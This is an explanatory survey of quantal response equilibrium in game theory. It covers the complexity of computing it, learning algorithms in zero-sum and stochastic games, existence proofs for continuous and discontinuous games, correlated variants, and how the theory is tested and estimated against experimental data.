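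Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in the early 1990s for searches of this kind. The class is defined by a problem about a network of 2ⁿ points, too many to list. A short program gives the next point and the previous point, if any, for each one, so the network consists of separate lines and loops. Given one end of a line, the task is to find any other end. Another end must exist because the network is finite, but following the line to it may take an exponential number of steps, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

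The walk through the rooms in the proof of Sperner's lemma is a search of this type. The rooms are the points and the doors are the connections, so finding a nearly fixed point of a continuous map belongs to PPAD. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game is PPAD-complete. Most researchers believe that PPAD-complete problems have no fast algorithm, though nobody has proved it.

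Exact fixed points can be harder to compute. With rational payoffs, a two-player game always has a Nash equilibrium with rational probabilities, but with three players all the equilibria may be irrational. For this case, Etessami and Yannakakis introduced FIXP, the class of problems of finding an exact fixed point of a continuous map built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima. According to *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (Shimizu, 2026), Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game is FIXP-complete. If the map is piecewise linear, the problem is in PPAD.

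Computing an exact logit QRE isn't in FIXP either, because the logit formula contains an exponential. In the prisoner's dilemma from Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the symmetric QRE satisfies exp(λ(4 + p)) = (1 − p)/p. Suppose that λ is rational and positive, and that p is algebraic, meaning it solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Then the exponent is algebraic and not zero, so by a theorem Lindemann proved in 1882, the left-hand side is not algebraic. But the right-hand side is algebraic, so p is not algebraic after all. No formula built from whole numbers, arithmetic and roots can therefore express p, whereas every problem in FIXP has at least one algebraic solution. In practice, computing a logit QRE always means approximating it.

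### Why high precision is hard

Even approximating a logit QRE is hard in general if λ is large. This follows from the bound on how far a QRE is from a Nash equilibrium. Take a two-player game in which each player has n actions and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an algorithm finds a profile σ that is nearly a QRE, meaning that the probability of any set of a player's actions under σ is within d of its probability under the logit response to σ.

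- A logit response to σ earns at most (ln n)/λ less than a best response.
- The player's strategy in σ earns at most d less than the logit response, because the two differ by at most d and payoffs differ by at most 1.

Therefore no player can gain more than (ln n)/λ + d by deviating. Setting λ = 2n ln n and d = 1/(2n) makes this bound 1/n, so σ is a 1/n-Nash equilibrium. With 100 actions, for example, λ is about 921, d is 0.005, and no player can gain more than 0.01.

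Finding a 1/n-Nash equilibrium in such games is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) states the result in this form and credits it to Chen and colleagues. A fast algorithm for approximate logit QRE at λ = 2n ln n would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly. An approximate QRE is a nearly fixed point, so finding one is also in PPAD and is therefore PPAD-complete.

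Hardness doesn't require precision this high. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) notes in its appendix that finding an n⁻ᶜ-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every constant c > 0. By the same calculation, a precision of 2nᶜ ln n is enough, however small c is.

A stronger assumption, PPAD-ETH, lowers the threshold further. It states that searching for the other end of a line takes roughly exponential time. Under this assumption, Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that for some constant ε, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player game takes more than polynomial time. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) gives the bound as N to the power (log N)^(1−o(1)), where N is the size of the game, so the exponent grows almost in proportion to log N.

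| Precision (two players, n actions, payoffs from 0 to 1) | Finding an approximate logit QRE |
|---|---|
| λ below 2 | Easy: repeated response converges |
| λ above a certain multiple of ln n | No polynomial-time algorithm if PPAD-ETH holds |
| λ of at least 2nᶜ ln n, for any fixed c > 0 | PPAD-hard |

With more players, a λ only slightly above ln n is enough. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends Rubinstein's result to every ε below 1, for a number of players that depends on ε but not on the number of actions. Preprints from 2026 by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude report algorithms for a standard problem in logic that would be fast enough to refute the related exponential time hypothesis. Deng and colleagues point out that the reported speedups don't directly contradict PPAD-ETH, because its original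 wording allows speedups of that size.

Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) prove a similar theorem in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*. They show that it is PPAD-hard to find a quantal Nash equilibrium, in which one player makes an exact best response and only the other is noisy. Their proof also uses a λ high enough to make the result an ε-Nash equilibrium. Yet they describe QRE as "computationally tractable", citing McKelvey and Palfrey and Turocy's path-following method. This can't hold for all games at high precision unless PPAD is easy, though it is a fair description of many games that people solve in practice.

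These are worst-case results, and the hard games are elaborate constructions that encode other problems. But Chen and colleagues proved that even when the payoffs are changed slightly at random, no algorithm finds exact two-player Nash equilibria quickly on average, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD quickly.

### The end of the branch

Path-following is meant to find one particular equilibrium, which may be harder to find than an arbitrary one. In almost every two-player game, each Nash equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, given by the sign of a determinant, and the indices add up to +1. In the stag hunt, the two equilibria where both hunters choose the same action have index +1, and the mixed equilibrium has index −1. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) explains that uniform play at λ = 0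 has index +1, and that the principal branch therefore ends at a Nash equilibrium of index +1 in almost every game.

They proved that finding an equilibrium of index +1 is complete for PPADS. This class is like PPAD, except that the search must find a point where a directed line stops, and a point where another line starts doesn't count. PPADS-complete problems are at least as hard as any problem in PPAD, and may be harder.

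Finding the equilibrium at the end of a specific path can be much harder still. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) proves that this problem is PSPACE-complete for several path-following methods, including Harsanyi and Selten's procedure for selecting an equilibrium. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The paper suggests that the result holds for such methods in general. If it extends to the logit branch, then even a fast algorithm for finding some Nash equilibrium wouldn't be enough to determine which one the branch selects.

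### Zero-sum games

Two-player zero-sum games are much easier. Linear programming finds a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, and a logit QRE is the solution of a single optimisation problem. With τ = 1/λ and payoff matrix A for Row, *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) writes it as

max over x, min over y: xᵀAy + τH(x) − τH(y).

Row chooses x to maximize this expression, and Column chooses y to minimize it. The entropy terms make it strictly concave in x and strictly convex in y, so a search cannot get stuck at a false solution.

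Repeatedly applying the response can still fail to converge. In ordinary matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, the QRE is uniform play at every λ. Near this equilibrium, each player's response multiplies the other's deviation from 1/2 by about λ, so play moves away from the equilibrium for any λ above 1. At λ = 10, averaging the response with current play converges if the response gets a small enough weight, but it takes about 460 rounds to gain each additional digit of accuracy.

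Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, proved that looking one step ahead makes convergence fast in every such game. In one of their methods, each round has two parts:

1. Each player calculates a provisional strategy proportional to x(a)^(1−w) · exp(wλu(a)), where x is the player's current strategy and u(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the opponent's current strategy. This is averaging again, but of the logarithms of the probabilities.

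2. Each player then goes back to x and applies the same formula, this time using payoffs against the opponent's *provisional* strategy.

In the example with λ = 10, ordinary averaging with weight w = 0.05 spirals away from the equilibrium, because each player keeps responding to a strategy that the other is about to leave. With the look-ahead step and the same weight, each further digit of accuracy takes about 14 rounds.

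For a general zero-sum game, the number of rounds needed to approximate the QRE to accuracy ε is at most proportional to λ times the largest payoff times log(1/ε), apart from logarithmic factors. This bound grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. Choosing λ proportional to 1/ε gives an ε-Nash equilibrium in a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/ε.

Ma extends this to networks of players whose payoffs add up to zero. For games with N players, H stages and A actions per player, a similar method reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium in about N²H³ log(A)/ε rounds. The players must know the payoffs and see one another's current strategies.

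Learning is slower if players see only the payoffs they receive. For this setting, *The Harder Path* (2026) compares the average of all strategies played over T rounds with the current strategy. The average can approach equilibrium with an error of order T^(−1/2), but the error of the current strategy can't in general shrink faster than T^(−1/4). At these rates, reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds for the average and 10,000 times as many for the current strategy. A method with strong regularisation, which adds a penalty like the entropy term to the payoffs, attains the T^(−1/4) rate.

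### QRE as a target for learning

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, often want the current strategy to converge, because it may be a large neural network and averaging thousands of past networks isn't practical. Without the entropy terms, simple learning rules can circle a Nash equilibrium indefinitely, so that only the average strategy approaches it. In zero-sum games, the entropy terms create a single equilibrium that the current strategies can reach, and a high λ puts it close to a Nash equilibrium.

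QRE also suits the algorithms these researchers already use. Many of these algorithms reward entropy, so that a program keeps trying different actions, and penalise large changes from its current strategy. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests an algorithm of this kind on a small two-player counting game whose QRE can be calculated by working backward from the end. At λ = 1, the algorithm converged to the QRE. The QRE at λ ≈ 33 was close to optimal play.

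Outside zero-sum games, these advantages aren't guaranteed. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) point out in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* that the amount of noise required to make a QRE easy to compute depends on the game, which the learners may not know in advance. They therefore make the players risk-averse as well as noisy, so that they prefer actions whose payoffs depend less on what the others do. If the players are risk-averse and noisy enough, simple learning rules find an equilibrium in polynomial time in every finite game, and the required levels of both don't depend on the payoffs. This equilibrium differs from the QRE of the original game, because the players no longer maximise expected payoff even when the noise is small.

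## Does the argument still work with several stages or infinitely many strategies?

The existence proof relies on three facts about finite games. The strategy profiles form a compact and convex set in Euclidean space, expected payoffs change continuously with the profile, and responses change continuously with expected payoffs. If a game has several stages, infinitely many periods or a continuum of strategies, at least one of these facts may not hold.

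### Games with stages

One way to handle a game with several stages is to list every complete plan a player could follow and treat each plan as a single action. The resulting game is finite, so it has a QRE. But in this model, each player makes one noisy choice at the start and then carries out the chosen plan without error.

In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1998) placed the noise at each decision instead. They split every player into agents, one for each decision point. A decision point may cover several positions in the game if the player who moves there can't tell them apart. Each agent has the same payoffs as its player and makes a quantal response to the behaviour of all the other agents, including the same player's later agents. An agent QRE is a QRE of this game among agents.

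There are finitely many agents with finitely many actions each, so the profiles again form a product of simplices. But the continuity of payoffs needs a new argument, because an agent cares about its expected payoff given that play has reached its decision point. This depends on conditional probabilities, whose denominators can be zero. For example, say the first player can stop the game or choose X or Y, and after X or Y the second player moves without seeing which was chosen. If X has probability x and Y has probability y, the second player should believe that X was chosen with probability x/(x + y). As x and y both go to zero, this fraction can approach any number from 0 to 1, so the second player's expected payoffs have no definite limit.

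Logit responses never come near this problem. Let R be the largest payoff range of any player and J the largest number of actions at any decision point. As in a game with one stage, every logit response gives each action at least the probability

c = 1 / (1 + (J − 1)exp(λR)).

We can therefore consider only profiles in which every probability is at least c. These profiles include uniform play and form a compact, convex set. We can delete any decision point that can be reached only through a chance move of probability zero. Play then reaches every remaining decision point with positive probability, because the probability of each path to it that avoids such chance moves is a product of finitely many positive numbers. The denominators are therefore never zero, so the payoffs are continuous on this set. The responses map the set into itself, and Brouwer's theorem gives an agent QRE.

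In an agent QRE, play reaches every decision point with positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines what players believe at each one. In a Nash equilibrium, play may never reach some decision points, and the probabilities of earlier moves then don't determine what a player there should believe. Sequential equilibrium, a standard refinement of Nash equilibrium, adds these beliefs and requires players to act optimally on them. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost all games with stages, the logit version of agent QRE selects a single sequential equilibrium.

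### A two-stage centipede game

In a centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing sum or pass. Goeree and colleagues describe one in which A can take at the first stage, which gives 4 to A and 1 to B. If A passes, B can take at the second stage, which gives 2 to A and 8 to B. Suppose the game ends after B's choice, with 16 for A and 4 for B if B passes too.

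B gets 8 from taking and 4 from passing, so B passes with probability r = 1/(1 + exp(4λ)). A gets 4 from taking. Passing gives A 2 if B takes and 16 if B passes, an average of 2 + 14r, so the average payoff from passing minus the payoff from taking is 14r − 2.

| λ | B's chance of passing | A's advantage from passing | A's chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.310 | 2.34 | 0.61 |
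| 0.5 | 0.119 | −0.33 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.018 | −1.75 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | −2.00 | 0.02 |

If both players best-respond exactly, B would take, so A takes first. In laboratory versions with more stages, however, fewer than 10% of first movers take immediately. With noise, A may pass in the hope that B will make a mistake. A small increase in precision makes A better at exploiting B's mistakes, so A passes more often at first. Once λ exceeds about 0.45, B's mistakes are too rare to justify the risk.

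This calculation didn't use a fixed-point theorem. When every player sees all earlier moves, we can start from the last decision and work backward, because each response depends only on later ones. Such a game therefore has exactly one logit agent QRE at each λ. We need Brouwer's theorem when players move simultaneously or can't see some earlier moves.

The version with complete plans gives quite different numbers, even though each player here moves only once. When B chooses a plan in advance, the choice matters only if A passes, which happens with probability x. B's expected loss from planning to pass is therefore 4x instead of 4, so B chooses less carefully. At λ = 1, A passes 47% of the time and B plans to pass 13% of the time in the QRE over plans, compared with 15% and 2% in the agent QRE.

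Agent QRE also depends on how a choice is divided into steps. Suppose three options are equally good. Someone who chooses among them all at once picks each a third of the time. Someone who first decides whether to choose option 1, and only then decides between options 2 and 3, picks option 1 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Under invariance, a traditional principle in game theory, the two procedures are equivalent. McKelvey and Palfrey regard the difference as a testable prediction.

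### Games without a last stage

Backward calculation is impossible if the game may go on forever. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) defines a discounted stochastic game as having finitely many states. In each period the players choose actions, which determine their current rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A reward t periods away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

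Eibelshäuser and Poensgen (2019), in *Markov Quantal Response Equilibrium and a Homotopy Method*, defined Markov QRE for these games and proved that every finite discounted stochastic game has one. A Markov strategy depends only on the current state, so it consists of one mixed strategy for each state. The quantity that replaces the one-shot payoff combines the present and the future. In the logit version that Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *EvoQRE*, write out, player i chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(λQᵢ(s, a)), where

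Qᵢ(s, a) = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state.

The value of a state is the player's expected discounted total from there on, if everyone follows the current profile.

A profile is again a point in a finite product of simplices, with one simplex for each player in each state. Only the continuity of Q needs an argument, because a value now adds up infinitely many future rewards. For a given profile, let r be the list of a player's expected rewards in each state and P the matrix of transition probabilities between states. The list of values V satisfies

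V = r + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹r,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because each row of P sums to 1, so multiplying a list by γP reduces its largest entry, in absolute value, to at most γ times its former size. A list v with v = γPv must therefore be zero. The entries of the inverse are quotients of polynomials in the players' probabilities, and their denominators are never zero. The values, and hence Q, are continuous in the profile, and Brouwer's theorem applies.

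If players repeat the prisoner's dilemma from Andreoni and Miller's experiment forever in a single state, today's action can't affect tomorrow's state. Both actions then have the same continuation value, so the Markov QRE is the one-shot QRE, with about 16% cooperation at λ = 0.4. But suppose the game continues only if both players cooperate, and otherwise ends with no further rewards. If each player cooperates with probability p and the value of still being in the game is V, cooperating is worth p(7 + γV) and defecting is still worth 4 + 8p.

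With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.4, this game has three symmetric Markov QRE, in which players cooperate about 21%, 68% and almost 100% of the time. In the last, V is close to 70, so defecting for 12 would greatly reduce a player's payoff. The example also shows why contraction arguments, which prove uniqueness, need a limit on the discount factor. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) uses such an argument for a risk-averse version of QRE, and its result holds only if γ is not too high.

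Every limit of logit Markov QRE as λ goes to infinity is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain in any state by changing strategy. Eibelshäuser and Poensgen also proved that a branch of logit Markov QRE leads from uniform play to a single equilibrium of this kind.

Pham and colleagues state an existence result that covers games with infinitely many states, but their proof has a gap. They measure the distance between two strategies by their largest difference in any state, and the set of strategies isn't compact in that distance. For example, let strategy n play action a in state n and action b in every other state, for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Any two of these strategies play different actions in some state, so they are a fixed distance apart and no subsequence converges.

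### A continuum of strategies

The same difficulty arises when a player chooses a price, a bid or a level of effort from an interval. A mixed strategy is then a probability density, and the logit response to expected payoffs u(x) is the density

f(x) = exp(λu(x)) / ∫ exp(λu(y)) dy.

No finite list of numbers describes every such density, so the set of strategies has infinitely many dimensions, and Brouwer's theorem fails there. For a counterexample, take all infinite sequences x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) whose squares add up to at most 1, and write ‖x‖² for the sum of the squares. This set is an infinite-dimensional ball, which is closed, bounded and convex. Let

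T(x) = (√(1 − ‖x‖²), x₁, x₂, x₃, …).

T is continuous, and the squares of the entries of T(x) always add up to 1, so T maps the ball into itself. A fixed point x would have ‖x‖ = 1, so its first entry would be √(1 − 1) = 0. Each later entry would equal the one before it, so every entry would be 0. Then ‖x‖ would be 0 rather than 1, so T has no fixed point.

The ball is closed and bounded but not compact. The sequences (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, …) and so on are all √2 apart, so no subsequence of them converges. Juliusz Schauder proved in 1930 that if K is a nonempty, compact and convex subset of a normed space, even one with infinitely many dimensions, then every continuous map from K into itself has a fixed point.

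Schauder's theorem follows from Brouwer's. For any ε > 0, finitely many balls of radius ε cover K. Replacing each value of the map by a weighted average of the centres of the balls that contain it, with weights that vary continuously, moves each value by less than ε. The new map sends the finite-dimensional convex hull of the centres into itself, so Brouwer's theorem gives it a fixed point. The original map moves that point by less than ε. Because K is compact, some sequence of these points converges as ε shrinks to 0, and by continuity the limit is a fixed point of the original map.

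Now suppose that finitely many players each choose a number from 0 to 1, and that payoffs are continuous functions of all the choices, with a range of at most R. We measure the distance between two densities by their largest difference at any point. To use Schauder's theorem, we need a compact set of densities that the logit response maps into itself.

1. The responses have a uniform bound. In the formula for f(x), the numerator is at most exp(λR) times the denominator, so no response ever exceeds exp(λR), whatever the others do.

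2. The responses are equicontinuous, meaning that one δ works for all of them at once. Payoffs are uniformly continuous, so for every ε there is a δ such that moving a player's own choice by less than δ changes the payoff by less than ε, for every combination of the others' choices. Averaging over those choices preserves this. The density therefore changes by a factor between exp(−λε) and exp(λε), so by at most exp(λR)(exp(λε) − 1), and this limit is the same for every response.

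3. Let K contain all profiles of densities that satisfy both limits. K includes uniform play, and it is closed and convex because averages of such densities satisfy the same limits. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, a closed set of functions on a compact interval is compact if it has a uniform bound and is equicontinuous. So K is compact, and the response map sends K into itself.

4. The response map is continuous. If the others' densities change by a small amount everywhere, their averages of a bounded payoff change only slightly, and so does the logit density.

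Schauder's theorem then gives a logit QRE at every finite λ. The interval must be bounded. If players could choose any real number and all choices were equally good, the logit response would have to be a uniform density on the whole line, which doesn't exist.

In some games with continuous strategies, we can prove that a QRE exists without Schauder's theorem. Suppose two boats share a fishing ground, and a crew that fishes with effort x earns x(1 − 3y) when the other's effort is y, with both efforts between 0 and 1. The expected payoff is x(1 − 3m), where m is the mean of the other crew's effort, so only that mean matters. A symmetric QRE is a number m that equals the mean of the density proportional to exp(λ(1 − 3m)x) on [0, 1], and the intermediate value theorem shows that such an m exists. At λ = 10 the solution is m ≈ 0.38, which lies between the mean of 1/2 under uniform play and the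 effort of 1/3 in the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

### When payoffs jump

Many economic games have jumps in their payoffs, because the lowest price wins all the customers or the highest bid wins the object. In the traveler's dilemma, two travelers who have lost identical suitcases each claim between 80 and 200 dollars. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, but adds r dollars for the traveler who claimed less and subtracts r dollars for the one who claimed more. In the Nash equilibrium both claim 80, because each would rather undercut the other.

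If the other traveller is certain to claim 100 and r = 5, a claim of 99.99 earns 104.99 and a claim of 100.01 earns only 95. This jump in payoff makes the second step of the proof fail. At λ = 0.1, the response density drops by 63% at 100. If the other traveller's claim rises to 100.02, the drop moves to 100.02, and the density at 100.01 changes abruptly.

The remedy is to admit only strategies with bounded densities. This loses no equilibria, since every logit response has such a density. If the other's claims have density f and distribution function F, a tie has probability zero, and the slope of the expected payoff at a claim of x is

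1 − F(x) − 2r·f(x).

A player who raises their claim slightly gains the increase if the other's claim is higher, but risks overtaking it, which costs 2r. When f is at most M, the slope of the expected payoff lies between −2rM and 1. The expected payoffs are therefore equicontinuous even though the payoff itself jumps, and the rest of the proof still works. If claims must be whole dollars, only 121 claims are possible, so the finite proof applies directly.

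The slope also implies that the best claim against someone who chooses uniformly between 80 and 200 is 190 for r = 5 but 80 for r = 80. A noisy player's claims therefore depend on the penalty, as people's claims do in experiments, while the Nash claim is always 80.

### When the response itself jumps

Even with continuous payoffs, the argument fails if players react to some discontinuous feature of them. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studies players who may care about an action's best and worst possible payoffs as well as its average payoff. Suppose that in matching pennies each player makes a logit response, with λ = 1, to an action's expected payoff plus a quarter of its highest possible payoff.

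If Column never plays Left, Up always pays −1 and Down always pays 1, so Row plays Up about 8% of the time. But if Column plays Left even once in a million games, the highest possible payoff from Up is 9. A quarter of the difference between 9 and 1 is 2, which almost exactly offsets Up's lower average, so Row plays Up about half the time. Row's response jumps at p = 0, so the response map isn't continuous and Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to it.

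Sandomirskiy and colleagues apply Brouwer's theorem to a modified map instead. In this map, the highest and lowest payoffs of an action range over everything the opponents could do, including actions that they never choose. These are fixed numbers for each action, so the map is continuous and has a fixed point. Because the response is still logit, every action has positive probability at the fixed point. The highest and lowest payoffs are therefore the same in both maps, and the profile is a fixed point of the original map too. In the example, the fixed point is q ≈ 0.890 and p ≈ 0.174, so Row plays Up more often than in the ordinary logit QRE, where q ≈ 0.759.

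The argument depends on noise. The same game has no equilibrium if the players maximise exactly. Row prefers Up whenever Column sometimes plays Left, but if Row always plays Up, Column never plays Left. Row then prefers Down, Column responds with Left, and Row returns to Up. Sandomirskiy and colleagues proved that exact equilibria exist in every game only if the highest and lowest payoffs carry no weight, whereas logit equilibria always exist. The usual limit argument also fails here, because as λ grows, the logit equilibria approach q = 1/2 and p = 0, where Row would strictly prefer Down.

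### Correlated play

So far, the players have randomised independently. In correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player which action to take. The players know the probabilities, and each does best by obeying if the others do.

*Quantal Correlated Equilibrium in Normal Form Games* (Černý, An and Zhang, 2022) adds noise to correlated equilibrium by letting each player receive a private signal and make a quantal response to it. In one version, the equilibrium is an agent QRE of the larger game that includes the signals, with one agent for each signal a player might receive. It therefore exists whenever the responses are continuous. The paper's formula multiplies payoffs by the probability of the signal, which for logit responses has the same effect as lowering λ after rare signals.

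Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proposed a concept that uses no response function at all. They intended it for games involving people, AI systems or both. Let ρ be a probability distribution over combinations of actions. For each player i and each action a, the modeller chooses a slack κᵢ(a) ≥ 0 and requires, for every alternative action b, that

Σ ρ(a, a₋ᵢ)[uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ κᵢ(a),

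where the sum runs over the others' actions a₋ᵢ. The left-hand side is the expected gain from playing b whenever the recommendation is a, multiplied by the probability of that recommendation. If every slack is zero, these are the conditions for a correlated equilibrium. The correlated QRE is the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy all the inequalities.

The existence proof maximizes entropy over the set of permitted distributions instead of looking for a fixed point of a response map. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and the distribution it produces satisfies the inequalities, so the set isn't empty. Since finitely many linear inequalities define the set, it is compact and convex. Entropy is continuous and strictly concave, so it has exactly one maximum there, and each choice of slacks therefore gives exactly one correlated QRE. The proof needs Brouwer's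 theorem only to show that a Nash equilibrium exists. It can avoid even this use, because Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler proved in 1989, without a fixed-point theorem, that correlated equilibria exist.

In Andreoni and Miller's prisoner's dilemma, a slack of about 0.63 for every action leads each player to cooperate 15.5% of the time, close to the logit QRE at λ = 0.4. But both cooperate in only 1.3% of games, compared with 2.4% if they chose independently. Zhao and colleagues consider it an advantage to be able to represent this dependence between the players' choices, but two strangers who choose at the same time, with nothing to coordinate on, have no obvious way to produce it.

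Uniqueness also has a drawback, because it can exclude equilibria in which players coordinate more often. In the game where two players get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, uniform play satisfies the inequalities for every choice of slacks, and no distribution has higher entropy. The correlated QRE is therefore always uniform, and the players match only half the time. At λ = 3, logit QRE allows two equilibria besides uniform play, and the players match 87% of the time in each.

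## Can the theory be tested, and does it match how people play?

Every finite game has a QRE for every continuous response function, so the theory always makes a prediction. Whether data could contradict the theory depends on which distributions are allowed for the random shocks to payoffs. Haile and colleagues proved that if any distribution is allowed, QRE can explain any behaviour in any finite game, as long as every action has positive probability.

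### How to explain anything

The proof constructs shocks that produce the desired choice probabilities. Suppose that action 1 has a payoff of 1 and action 2 has a payoff of 2, and we want the player to choose the worse action with probability s. In the simple version in Goeree and colleagues' 2005 paper, action 2 has no shock. Action 1 has a shock of 2 with probability s and a shock of −2s/(1 − s) otherwise, which averages to zero. When the shock is 2, action 1 has a total of 3, so the player chooses it. Otherwise its total is below 1, so the player chooses action 2. The player therefore chooses the worse action with probability s. For s = 0.9, the two shocks are 2 and −18.

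The same trick works in a game, because the profile we want to explain fixes everyone's expected payoffs. In matching pennies, suppose Row plays Up with probability q = 0.1 and Column plays Left with probability p = 0.9. Up then pays Row 8.8 more than Down on average, yet Row plays Down 90% of the time. To explain this, let the shock to Down be 17.6 with probability 0.9 and −158.4 otherwise. For Column, Left is better by 1.6, so a shock to Right of 3.2 with probability 0.1, and of about −0.36 otherwise, makes Column play Left 90% of the time. With these shocks the profile is a QRE.

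McKelvey and Palfrey's definition requires the shocks to have a density, but these shocks take only two values. Haile and colleagues therefore replace each value with a narrow normal distribution and show that the match can still be exact.

The shocks so far are independent but have different distributions. Shocks with the same distribution work just as well if they may be correlated. Let the shock to action 2 be uniform between 0 and 20, and let the shock to action 1 be 2 higher, except that whenever this would exceed 20 we subtract 20. Both shocks are then uniform between 0 and 20. But 90% of the time action 1 has the larger shock, by enough to overcome its lower payoff. (Subtracting 10 from both makes them average zero.)

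Unless the modeller restricts the noise in advance, a good fit in one game is therefore no evidence for QRE, even if people played the game many times. Haile and colleagues stress that this isn't a criticism of QRE itself.

### What the restrictions rule out

Goeree and colleagues accepted the theorem and responded by restricting the noise. If the shocks are interchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when the actions are relabeled, players choose better actions more often than worse ones. Neither construction above uses interchangeable shocks. One can also assume the regularity axioms directly.

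In matching pennies, monotonicity alone rules out most outcomes. Let p be the probability that Column plays Left and q the probability that Row plays Up. If p were below 1/6, Down would be better for Row, so q would be below 1/2. But then Left would be better for Column, so p would be above 1/2, which is a contradiction. Therefore p is at least 1/6, so Row plays Up at least half the time and Column plays Left at most half the time. The permitted outcomes form a rectangle with sides 1/2 and 1/3, which covers one sixth of the square of possible profiles. If Row's payoff for Up and Left is X ≥ 1 instead of 9, the rectangle covers (X − 1)/(4X + 12) of the square, which is never more than a quarter. At X = 1, the only permitted outcome is for both players to choose evenly.

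Regular QRE also predicts that Row plays Up more often as X rises, if the response functions stay the same. If X rose and q did not, Column would play Left at least as often as before. Up would then be more attractive to Row, so q would rise, contradicting the assumption. In a Nash equilibrium q stays at 1/2 whatever X is, so this own-payoff effect distinguishes the two theories.

The theorem and the reply are compatible, because unrestricted QRE makes no testable predictions about a single game, while mild restrictions allow it to make some. Researchers still disagree about how much the usual practice restricts it. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues call the criticism irrelevant, because researchers nearly always assume independent, identically distributed shocks and normally use the same model for every treatment in an experiment. But Haile and colleagues observe that papers typically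 estimate a new λ for each treatment, which partly relaxes these restrictions.

Even the logit form with a single λ may rule out few patterns of play. Haile and colleagues point to a 3×3 zero-sum game in McKelvey and Palfrey's original paper. Each player has one action so risky that a logit responder almost never uses it once λ passes a threshold. Above that threshold, different values of λ can produce nearly any split of the remaining probability between the other two actions, as long as the Nash action gets at least half. Haile and colleagues recommend calculating the range of possible QRE before judging how well the model fits the data.

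### Estimating λ

The usual estimate of λ is the one whose QRE makes the observed choices most probable. If players in role i chose action a on Nᵢ(a) occasions, one maximises

Σ Nᵢ(a) ln σᵢ(a)

over all the logit QRE σ of the game, where the sum runs over every player's actions. A program can follow the principal branch and record where this sum is highest.

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted logit QRE in this way to data from several earlier experiments, including one by Jack Ochs. Ochs's subjects played a version of matching pennies. Row gets X if the players choose Up and Left, and 1 if they choose Down and Right. Column gets 1 in the other two cases, and all other payoffs are 0. Sixteen subjects played each game for 56 to 64 rounds, with new partners drawn at random. When X = 4, the Nash equilibrium is for Row to play Up with probability 0.5 and Column to play Left with probability 0.2. *Quantal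 response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation* (Bland and Turocy, 2024) reproduces McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates for this game and compares them with those of a quicker method.

| Rounds | Observed (Up, Left) | Best-fitting QRE | λ | λ by the quicker method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527, 0.366 | 0.615, 0.383 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 0.573, 0.393 | 0.610, 0.405 | 1.57 | 1.52 |
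| 33–48 | 0.610, 0.302 | 0.614, 0.301 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 0.455, 0.285 | 0.500, 0.200 | infinite | 0 |

The quicker method uses the observed frequencies as the players' beliefs. Given the frequencies in the first 16 rounds, the expected payoff is 0.23 cents higher for Up than for Down and 0.06 cents higher for Right than for Left. With the payoffs fixed at these values, λ = 1.01 fits the choices best. This method doesn't require solving for an equilibrium, so researchers have used it for auctions with many possible bids. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, put the practical limit for the full method at about 100 strategies in total.

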